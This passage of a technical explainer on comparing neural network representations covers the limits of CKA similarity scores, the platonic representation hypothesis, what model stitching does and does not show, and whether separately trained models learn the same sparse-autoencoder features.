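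A high CKA between two layers doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on one will work on the other, even after the best possible rotation. Suppose a layer has one feature with variance 100 and fifty features with variance 1, all uncorrelated. Deleting the fifty small features removes a third of the variance, but the CKA between the original layer and what remains is 0.998. A probe for any of the fifty would fail on the reduced layer because the feature it detects is gone.

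Real networks behave similarly. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments by other researchers, who removed low-variance components from networks' activations. This made probes significantly less accurate but barely changed CKA.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured the effect by comparing image models with language models that read captions of the same photographs. They used CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. CKA between image and language models was 83% to 92% of its value between two image models. For RSA, the figure was 51% to 58%. Three components carried 80% of CKA's weight. RSA between image and language models was 0.75 with those three alone, and it fell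 to 0.55 as the researchers added the rest. The smaller components were similar across models of the same kind, so they weren't noise.

### Outliers and small samples

Moving a group of inputs can ruin CKA even when it makes no difference to the task. Davari and colleagues proved what happens when part of a set of activations stays in place and the rest moves a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and modified sets approaches

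ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √D,

where ρ is the fraction that stays in place (at most half), m is the mean of that fraction, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of the original activations, and D is their effective number of dimensions.

In one experiment, researchers sampled 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with a narrow gap between the cubes, and moved one cube away from the other. Distances within each cube stayed the same and the cubes remained separate, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement. They then took a trained CIFAR-10 classifier's activations for 10,000 images and moved all the activations for one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single image could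 also lower CKA drastically, but they had to be moved much farther.

An outlier that both networks share raises CKA instead, because it dominates both tables of dot products. Davari and colleagues cite research that traced very high CKA scores between the late layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs. The huge first-token activations that de Varda and colleagues left out of their comparison could inflate CKA in the same way.

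Davari and colleagues also trained a network to have whatever CKA scores they chose between its own layers, including a pattern shaped like a Christmas tree, while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers as similar as possible by CKA, and to 85.4% when they made them as different as possible. In a network whose layers they had made more similar, the method had moved some images from one class far away from the rest, as in the theorem. Ordinary training doesn't aim for particular CKA scores, so this doesn't show that typical scores are wrong. The researchers say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and they recommend using several similarity scores together.

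Small samples also raise CKA above zero for unrelated networks. If two layers of width d contain independent Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, their CKA on n inputs averages about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs and a width of 8,192, that is 0.89. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller, but it still makes wide models look more alike than narrow ones. CCA is worse because invertible linear maps don't change it, and it would give these two noise layers a perfect score. For overlap between sets of k nearest neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

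Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that depth also inflates scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

Their correction works for any score. They shuffle one model's inputs 200 times, so that the two models' activations no longer correspond to the same inputs, and recompute the score each time. The value τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero, and a score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative. If a study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, they also take the highest score in each shuffle. For CKA, the results closely match those of an existing bias-correction formula, discussed in *Correcting Biased Centered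 Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

### The platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim based on similarity scores is that AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. According to the hypothesis, images and sentences are like those shadows, and models trained on either will increasingly recover the same statistical model of the reality behind them.

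Huh and colleagues characterise each representation by a table of dot products between its vectors for different inputs, and they expect these tables to converge. This doesn't mean that models will come to share a coordinate system, because two models could fit the hypothesis perfectly and still have completely different axes.

Their theoretical argument also does not determine the axes. It assumes a world of discrete events, each with exactly one image and one caption. A model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or were drawn at random. For the ideal model f, the dot product f(a)·f(b) equals a constant plus the pointwise mutual information of a and b, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than by chance. This mutual information is the same whether two events are observed as images or as captions, so the image model and the caption model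 learn the same table of values. Replacing f with Qf for any rotation Q leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the rotated model is also ideal.

Later theoretical work makes this freedom explicit. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) states a "Platonic Representation Theorem" that models of different modalities reach the same solution up to a rotation if the modalities depict the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also describes language and vision models as agreeing approximately up to a rotation.

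In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They then compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours at the best-matching pair of layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether this meant strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. They chose nearest neighbours after CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality, reasoning that the exact similarity a model assigns to an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

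### Shared neighbours, but how near?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before correction, CKA rose with the language models' ability, with a correlation of 0.86. After correction, the correlation fell to 0.45, and they conclude that the apparent trend came largely from the models' width and depth. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85 after correction. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

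Koepke and colleagues object that these neighbours aren't very near. In a collection of only 1,024 images, the 10 nearest make up about 1% of the total, and two models may pick the same ones because nothing closer is available. With millions of images, a vision model can find a car in the same pose as the original, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between a vision and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall doesn't come from the measure alone. When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection, the agreement across modalities didn't fall. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

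They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer fit the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and overlap with a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions but 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The trend didn't extend to mathematical reasoning. Herbst and colleagues respond to the claim that the trend has stopped, but they don't resolve the objection about near neighbours, because they also used 1,024 images and 10 neighbours.

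With better captions, the overlap between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same modality. The vision-language overlap was also higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. CLIP's encoders share a coordinate system in the practical sense that we can compare an image with a sentence by taking the dot product of their vectors. The separately trained models need a fitted map for that comparison despite their higher overlap, so the overlap score doesn't rank pairs of models by how well their coordinates agree.

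Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement between vision and language models, although the language models had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. Similarly, Kornblith and colleagues found that separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers shared a subspace of only about 10 dimensions, one for each class, in a late layer with 64 units. Two such models may therefore share little outside a small part of the space, so a rotation fitted between them may align only that part well.

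The models may not be converging on reality itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence also fits a more modest explanation, in which large datasets lead models to organise information in similar, useful ways.

### The same attributes in different directions

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why models agree about neighbours but not about distances. They write a model's representation of an input x as

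f(x) = A(z ⊙ m) + η.

The list z uses zeros and ones to show which attributes x has, m gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the attributes' directions, and η is noise. Only z is the same in every model. Run B has the same attributes and strengths as run A but different directions. In run C, feature two also has a different strength.

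If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the dot product of two inputs' representations is roughly what you get by multiplying the two strengths of each shared attribute and adding up the results. Inputs that share many attributes are therefore close together in every good model. The exact distances depend on the strengths, which vary from model to model.

The researchers tested this by training SAEs on the activations of vision, language and other models and comparing nearest neighbours among the SAE codes. The codes often agreed better across modalities than the original activations did. This fits their account, but an SAE also discards small components of the activations, so some of the improvement may come from removing noise. The test also doesn't show that individual SAE features match, because an input's neighbours stay the same if we reorder the entries of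 every code in the same way.

Two other predictions also held. Subtracting each model's average activation and then scaling the vectors to length 1 consistently raised the agreement. An offset common to all of a model's vectors changes the angles between them, so it can lower a nearest-neighbour score based on angles even when the models share structure. Agreement between language models and text-embedding models was higher for common English words than for rare ones. It fell roughly in line with one over the square root of a word's frequency, as we would expect if models learn rare words from too few examples.

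Bangachev and colleagues disagree with Gröger and colleagues about why wider models look more alike. They found that the directions in SAE dictionaries are closer to perpendicular in wider models, which should reduce interference between attributes and make the models' similarities agree better. Part of the increase in similarity would then be real. CKA still needs a correction, though, because it also rises with width for pure noise.

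None of these scores provides a way to use one model's activations in another. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) makes this criticism of the evidence for the platonic hypothesis, most of which is observational. A more direct test is to connect part of one network to part of another and see whether the combination works.

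## What does it show when two networks can be stitched together?

A successful stitch shows that a simple map can turn one network's activations into inputs that another network's later layers can use for a particular task. It doesn't show that the networks share a coordinate system, because the map can correct for differences between their coordinates. It also doesn't show that they rely on the same information. Researchers have stitched a network that recognises colours into one that recognises shapes, and have also replaced the first network with clustered random noise.

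### Joining two halves

Stitching joins the first layers of one trained network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver. Researchers freeze both parts and put a small map between them. If f is the sender's part, g the receiver's part and s the map, the stitched network computes g(s(f(x))) for an input x. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error on test data minus the intact receiver's error. A penalty near zero means the receiver's later layers work about as well with the sender's first layers as with their own.

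The map has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. In convolutional image networks, it is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channels at every position in the image. For a layer with 64 channels, such a map has 4,160 adjustable numbers. In transformers, a single affine map applies to every token.

A stitch tests different things depending on how researchers choose the map. With no map, the receiver gets the sender's activations unchanged, so the stitch can work only if the coordinates already agree. In direct matching, researchers fit the map to bring the sender's activations as close as possible to the receiver's own activations for the same inputs. A Procrustes fit is direct matching in which the map is a rotation. In task-loss matching, researchers keep the receiver frozen and train the map to make the receiver's final answers correct, even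 if the mapped activations differ from the receiver's own.

Stitching without a map fails badly, as it did when Moschella and colleagues connected the encoder of one MNIST autoencoder to the decoder of another. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tried it on image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. The cross-entropy between the stitched network's predictions and the receiver's averaged 4.69 for one architecture and 6.99 for another. Giving all ten classes equal probability would score 2.30, so the stitched networks were assigning high probability to wrong classes.

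### Franken-CNNs

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), where they called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs". The receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with a 43% error rate on ImageNet. Without a map, the hybrids' error was above 99%, close to chance for 1,000 classes. With a map trained on the task, a sender also trained on ImageNet brought the error down to 43% at the first convolutional layer, 46% at the next three and 50% at the fifth. A sender trained to recognise places instead of objects did equally well at the first layer, but its error rose to 65% at the fifth. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and later ones are more specific to the task.

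Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to test more broadly whether good networks end up alike. They trained pairs of networks from different random seeds on CIFAR-10, using six architectures that included a vision transformer. Stitching at any layer raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. Pairs trained on separate sets of images gave similar results.

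Bansal and colleagues also stitched ImageNet networks that had learned their features without labels into a network trained with labels, and accuracy fell by up to about 5 points. For a similar pair on CIFAR-10, the drop was at most 3 points, although the CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. They argue that stitching is the better guide here because it ignores features that the task doesn't need. Adding 1,000 random coordinates to a layer lowers CKA, for example, but a stitching map can discard them.

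A network trained on 10,000 images became more accurate when it received the first layers of a network trained on 25,000. First layers from wider networks, or from networks trained for longer, also improved accuracy. Bansal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that more resources produce better versions of the same representation.

One control used an untrained network as the sender, to test whether the map alone could solve the task. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the map can't solve the task from just any input. A trained sender could still sort the images correctly for a different reason than the receiver does.

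### What kind of map is enough?

Csiszárik and colleagues compared several kinds of map between networks trained from different seeds. On ResNet-20, maps trained on the task loss gave near-perfect accuracy, while maps fitted by least squares to match activations directly did much worse and failed completely at several layers. Direct matching can fail because least squares gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones the receiving network uses. Task-trained maps also did better when both kinds were restricted to rank 4, 8 or 16. At later layers, a Procrustes rotation matched the accuracy of an unrestricted least-squares map, so stretching and shearing added little there.

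They also forced most of the map's entries towards zero to see whether each channel in one network needed only a few channels from the other. With 84% of the entries at zero, a task-trained map kept 92% of the receiver's accuracy. With 97% at zero, it kept 77%, while a directly matched map kept only 12%. If one network's channels were just a relabelling of the other's, the map would need only one nonzero entry per channel, so these results agree with the weak matches between individual units in earlier sections.

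Csiszárik and colleagues started from the least-squares map and then trained it on the task. As the stitched network's predictions improved, its activations at the join moved away from the receiver's own. Some movement was inevitable, because the least-squares map was already the closest possible fit. Even so, a stitched network's score can improve while the match between representations gets worse.

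### Layers that don't match themselves

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) tested whether stitching accuracy can identify matching layers. The study used ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers, each trained on CIFAR-10 from a different seed. It repeated the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues had used on CKA, and added an easier version within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. The table gives the share of layers matched correctly.

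| Measure of similarity | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other seed, ResNet | Other seed, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a task-trained map | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy with a directly matched map | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Remaining distance after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
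| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task-trained maps, a transformer layer usually looked more similar to some other layer than to itself. Near-ties probably explain part of this, since most stitched networks were highly accurate and small differences decided the ranking. But near-ties between distant layers are also a problem, because if the first and last layers of a network can replace each other with almost no penalty, a low penalty is weak evidence that two layers do the same job.

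Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the task-trained maps produced activations that the receiver would never produce itself. For each layer, they trained a detector to tell its normal activations from foreign ones. In most cases, the detector completely separated the stitched activations from the normal ones. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the map started as the identity and training changed it. Direct matching gave high accuracy only when the detector classified the stitched activations as normal.

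### Colours, birdsong and noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained networks to rely on different information in images of MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds. One network learned to recognise the digit while the colour varied at random, and another learned to recognise the colour while the digit varied at random. Smith and colleagues then trained the map on images in which each digit always had its own colour, so either property gave the right answer. The colour network could be stitched into the digit network at every layer, and the result was more accurate than the digit network alone.

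The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained the sender on plain coloured images with no digits, and used the same kind of images to train and test the map. The receiver was an ordinary digit classifier with 99.0% accuracy. The stitched network scored 100% at every layer, even though its inputs contained no shapes.

They then replaced the sender with artificial activations, scattered around one random vector for each class. These stitched into the digit network as well. The table shows the same test on an ImageNet classifier, along with two pairs of trained networks. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which local texture no longer indicates the class.

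| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes into birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Stylized ImageNet into ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

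Each column gives the accuracy when the map is placed just before that part of the receiver. From the third block onwards, the ImageNet classifier was more accurate with noise than it is with photographs.

Successful stitching just before the final classifier shows very little, because the classifier and the map are both linear and together amount to a linear probe on the sender's activations. The birdsong network's 88.4% therefore shows only that a linear probe could tell the ten kinds of image apart. The results at earlier points are stronger evidence against using stitching to measure similarity, because the noise has to pass through several nonlinear layers of the receiver.

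These experiments also suggest that a receiver can improve without receiving a better representation. The colour network improved the digit network, but at some layers the digit network also improved the colour network, and they can't both have the better representation. Smith and colleagues raised a network's accuracy by stitching it to itself, so the map must add some processing.

### Why clusters are enough

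The map only has to send each class to activations that the receiver already assigns to the right label. Suppose a receiver recognises shapes, with circles at (1, 0) and squares at (−1, 0), and a sender recognises colours, with red at (0, 3) and blue at (0, −3). If every circle in the data is red and every square is blue, a map that rotates the space 90 degrees clockwise and scales it to a third of its size gives perfect accuracy. The stitched network would classify a blue circle as a square, but this error doesn't lower the measured accuracy because the test data contain no blue circles.

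The same trick works with more classes. An affine map can send ten class centres to any ten points we choose, provided the centres don't all lie in an affine subspace of fewer than nine dimensions. Ten random vectors in a wide layer meet this condition. If the activations stay close enough to their centres, the map sends every activation in a class to the region where the receiver gives the desired answer, regardless of what the classes have in common.

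Two more experiments by Smith and colleagues support this explanation. Accuracy fell when they scattered the noise more widely around its centres. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the map so that each digit would get the next digit's label. This worked well, especially at later layers, even though the network must represent a 7 differently from an 8 to tell them apart. Weak clustering could also explain why the Stylized ImageNet network failed as a sender, since it wasn't very accurate on its own task.

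Bansal and colleagues' results remain valid, but they support a narrower conclusion. Two networks trained on the same images from different seeds may well use the same features, but a low stitching penalty on a ten-class task would also appear if they used different features that sorted the images into the same ten groups.

### Stricter tests

One remedy is to allow only rotations. Rotations preserve distances, so they can match two sets of class centres only if both sets have the same shape. This excludes many accidental matches, but not all. If all the centres are equally far apart, a rotation can still pair the classes in any order, for example by sending each digit to the next.

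Direct matching is also stricter because the map must reproduce how the receiver's activations vary within each class as well as between classes. Balogh and Jelasity recommend it after testing whether layers that stitched poorly also differed in how well a linear probe could read the labels. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98 across twelve combinations of test, dataset and architecture. They still consider task-trained maps useful for showing that two representations are incompatible, because the representations have then failed even a lenient test. The map must be trained well to support that conclusion, since a stitch may fail only because the optimiser missed a map that would have worked.

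Direct matching still doesn't solve the problem of correlated cues. In the example of red circles and blue squares, least squares gives the same misleading map. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) found this problem in practice in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with an added coloured pixel that revealed the class, and stitched it into a receiver trained on the normal images. At deep layers, the stitched network agreed closely with the receiver with both direct matching and task-loss matching.

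Their solution is to start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activations at the join are almost the same as for a real photograph. They then train the map on images made this way, with the receiver's own response to each one as the target, and test it on real images. If the receiver also responds to the artificial image much as it does to the photograph, the map changes little. If the receiver depends on information missing from the sender's activations, the targets are unrelated to the photograph and the map fails.

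With this method, agreement for the sender that relied on the coloured pixel fell to chance. Agreement between two ordinary seeds also fell more sharply than when Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a network to itself, so seeds differ in ways the usual test misses. It isn't clear how much those differences matter for real photographs, because the artificial images are unlike anything the networks saw in training. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check such methods against.

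The best control depends on what the stitch is meant to prove. Replacing the sender with an untrained network tests whether the map can learn the task alone, while replacing the sender's activations with noise clustered by class tests whether separating the classes is enough for stitching to work. If the noise stitches as well as the real sender, the result gives no evidence that the two networks share anything beyond the class labels.

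### What a success does establish

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) gives the conditions for a perfect stitch. If the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of its activations and the map can be as complex as necessary, a perfect stitch exists exactly when the sender's activations contain all the information about the answer that the receiver's do. If the set of maps is limited, the information must also be in a form that those maps and the receiver can use. For a given receiver, the increase in cross-entropy under the best available map measures how much usable information is missing.

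This relation is asymmetric. A layer's input can always replace its output if the layer itself can serve as the map, but the output may have lost information that the input contained. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch in both directions and keep the lower score. Even this test would not distinguish the colour network from the digit network, because colour and shape predict the labels equally well in the images used for stitching.

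Successful stitching is more informative when the task is more demanding. Two networks that hold the same information about ten kinds of object also hold the same information about whether a picture shows an animal, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. The most demanding task is to reconstruct the whole input. This need not matter to engineers who only want a working hybrid. *KLAS* (2026) stitches networks to get a better trade-off between accuracy and the amount of computation, and such a hybrid can be useful even if its parts originally relied on different information.

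### Stitching language models

Predicting the next token requires much finer distinctions than sorting images into ten classes. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens, but its activations have at most a few thousand dimensions, so an affine map can't move every token's cluster to an arbitrary position. Stitching language models should therefore provide better evidence of shared structure than stitching ten-class image classifiers.

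In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined smaller and larger models from the same family. They fitted affine maps in both directions between the residual streams by direct matching, with a penalty to make the two maps undo each other. The table gives cross-entropy loss on web text (lower is better).

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
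|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models and take them as support for a weak form of universality. The description is fair for GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium, whose loss is almost the same as the small model's. But every stitched model does worse than both of the models it came from. When the smaller Pythia model feeds the larger one, the loss is 0.85 higher than the larger model's, so the correct next token typically gets less than half the probability that the larger model gives it. The models clearly share a lot, but an affine map fitted this way doesn't make their parts interchangeable.

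Mapping the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%. This shows that the maps lose little information, but it doesn't show that the models are similar. The round trip never uses the larger model's layers, and almost any map into a wider space can be reversed.

These pairs differ in size as well as in starting weights, so they don't show how well two seeds of one language model would stitch. Zhou and colleagues used models of equal size in their experiment on capital cities. The experiment also avoids several of the objections to stitching, because its map was a rotation that they hadn't trained on the task and they included a noise control. However, the target model processed the rest of each sentence itself, which is easier than running the later layers entirely on another model's activations.

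## Do separate runs learn the same features?

Separately trained networks learn many of the same features, but the share is hard to measure. Researchers usually list a network's features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and each newly trained SAE produces a different list, even for the same network. Some of the apparent disagreement between two models therefore comes from the SAEs.

"The same features" can also mean several things. Both networks might have a feature for French text and one for German text. The angle between the French and German directions might also be the same in both. Each direction might even be the same list of numbers in both. Runs A and B in the four-input example have the same features, 90 degrees apart in both runs, but the directions differ between runs. A run with feature one along (1, 0) and feature two along (1, 1) would still have the same features, but 45 degrees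 apart.

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features. Research on it mostly tests whether the same features exist in both networks, and sometimes whether those features have the same geometric relations to each other. Neither result would imply that a probe or steering vector built for one network works unchanged in another.

### Comparing when features fire

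Researchers match features without shared coordinates by giving both models the same text and recording how strongly each feature fires on each token. Two features match if these records correlate. Suppose we train one small SAE on run A and another on run B. The entry for the positive half of feature one has the direction (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, so the cosine between the two directions is 0. But the entry's activations on the four inputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0 in both runs, so the correlation is 1.

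This comparison requires both models to split the text into the same tokens, or a way to align their tokens. It also needs a control, because researchers usually keep the best match for each feature from many thousands of candidates, and some unrelated candidates will correlate by chance.

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to individual units in four image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. All four had ImageNet accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%. In the first layer, correlations between matched units ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so some features of one network recurred almost exactly in another, while others seemed to be missing from it.

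Li and colleagues also compared two ways of matching units, one that let several units share a counterpart and one that required each unit to have its own. The two usually agreed, but where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. The researchers suggest that one network might use six units to represent human faces and another five, leaving the sixth without a counterpart even if both groups covered the same range of faces. They concluded that networks learn common low-dimensional subspaces but divide them among units differently.

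### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neuron activations on 100 million tokens of text across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For each MLP neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models. They then repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations in those models by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. A neuron's excess correlation is its average highest correlation in the first search minus its average highest correlation in the second, and they called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5.

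Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The test is strict, since a neuron with a best correlation of 0.7 fails if the rotated axes reach 0.25. The researchers acknowledge that no threshold is principled. The test also compares neurons one to one, so it misses a feature that one copy represents with one neuron and another with several.

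The neurons that passed tended to have counterparts in every copy. When each was paired with its best match in each of the other four copies, the highest and lowest correlations differed by only 0.105 on average. These neurons fire rarely but strongly, and they usually have a clear meaning. For example, one fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical texts.

If Cammarata's estimate that most neurons have one main function also holds for GPT-2, then having a clear function doesn't make a neuron likely to recur in separate training runs.

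### Features in Transformers and Mamba

SAE features match much better than neurons. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same data in *Towards Universality*. Mamba carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention heads. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every block of each model. For each Pythia feature, they then found the most correlated feature in any Mamba layer, measured over a million tokens.

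The average best correlation was 0.681, compared with 0.291 for neurons. With equally sparse random features in place of Mamba's, the average had less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.196. More than a quarter of the Pythia features had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. Counterparts tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one around layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

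The best matches were mostly simple features that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. These matches are weak evidence that two models have learned the same things, because the input already contains the token. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A low correlation doesn't prove that a feature is missing from the other model, because two features can concern the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it.

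### Do the features have the same arrangement?

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether matched features also have similar geometric relations. They paired SAE features from two models by correlation, then built a matrix of decoder directions for each model, with paired features in the same row. They compared the matrices using SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which usually compare arrangements of inputs rather than features.

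SAE features from middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B had an SVCCA similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. Their RSA similarity was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. In a further control on Pythia-70m, SAEs trained on the normal model had very low similarity to SAEs trained on a copy with random weights, so the similarity between trained models doesn't come from the text alone.

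These scores describe only the minority of features that remained after filtering. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or padding, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features shared one counterpart. These filters usually left about 20% of the pairs.

They interpret the results as evidence that the two feature spaces are similar up to transformations such as rotation. SVCCA can't show that the spaces differ only by a rotation, because it also ignores stretches and shears. RSA is a better test because it compares distances, which rotation preserves. Two arrangements that differed only by a rotation would score 1, far above the measured 0.195. That score may understate the similarity, though. Directions of length 1 that are almost perpendicular all lie about √2 apart, so small errors can scramble the ranking of distances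 that RSA uses. The matched features have related arrangements, but the evidence that a rotation connects them is weak.

Some groups of features were more similar across models than others. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Between two Gemma models, 21 features for countries had an SVCCA of 0.39, which wasn't significantly higher than for shuffled pairs.

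### Two dictionaries for one model

All of these SAE comparisons assume that an SAE reliably finds a model's features. Paulo and Belrose's experiment contradicts this. They changed only the SAE's random seed and got dictionaries that disagreed. The model's coordinates were identical, so the disagreement must come from the SAEs.

The researchers paired the features of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

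By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features, compared with 30% for the larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict with 86.5% accuracy whether the feature would fire. The feature's cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

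Agreement between runs fell as the dictionary grew and as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with ReLU units and an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each token. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

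The percentages depend on the definition of a match. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), one feature fires on the same kinds of text in three SAEs, although its decoder cosines with its counterparts are only 0.65 and 0.79. A cosine threshold of 0.7 would reject one of these matches. A high cosine also doesn't guarantee the same effect on the output, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting separately how many pairs pass each test.

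### Why comparisons need a within-model baseline

Suppose two models have exactly the same features, and SAEs trained on them overlap no more than two SAEs trained on one model. At Paulo and Belrose's rate for Pythia, researchers would find 42% of the features in both models, and the other 58% would wrongly seem specific to one model. Researchers studying universality therefore need to know how much two SAEs trained on one model overlap, as well as how well unrelated features match by chance.

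Wang and colleagues measured both. The table shows how well the features of their Pythia model matched each alternative.

| Compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random features | Below 0.196 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia model, with new SAEs | 0.806 |

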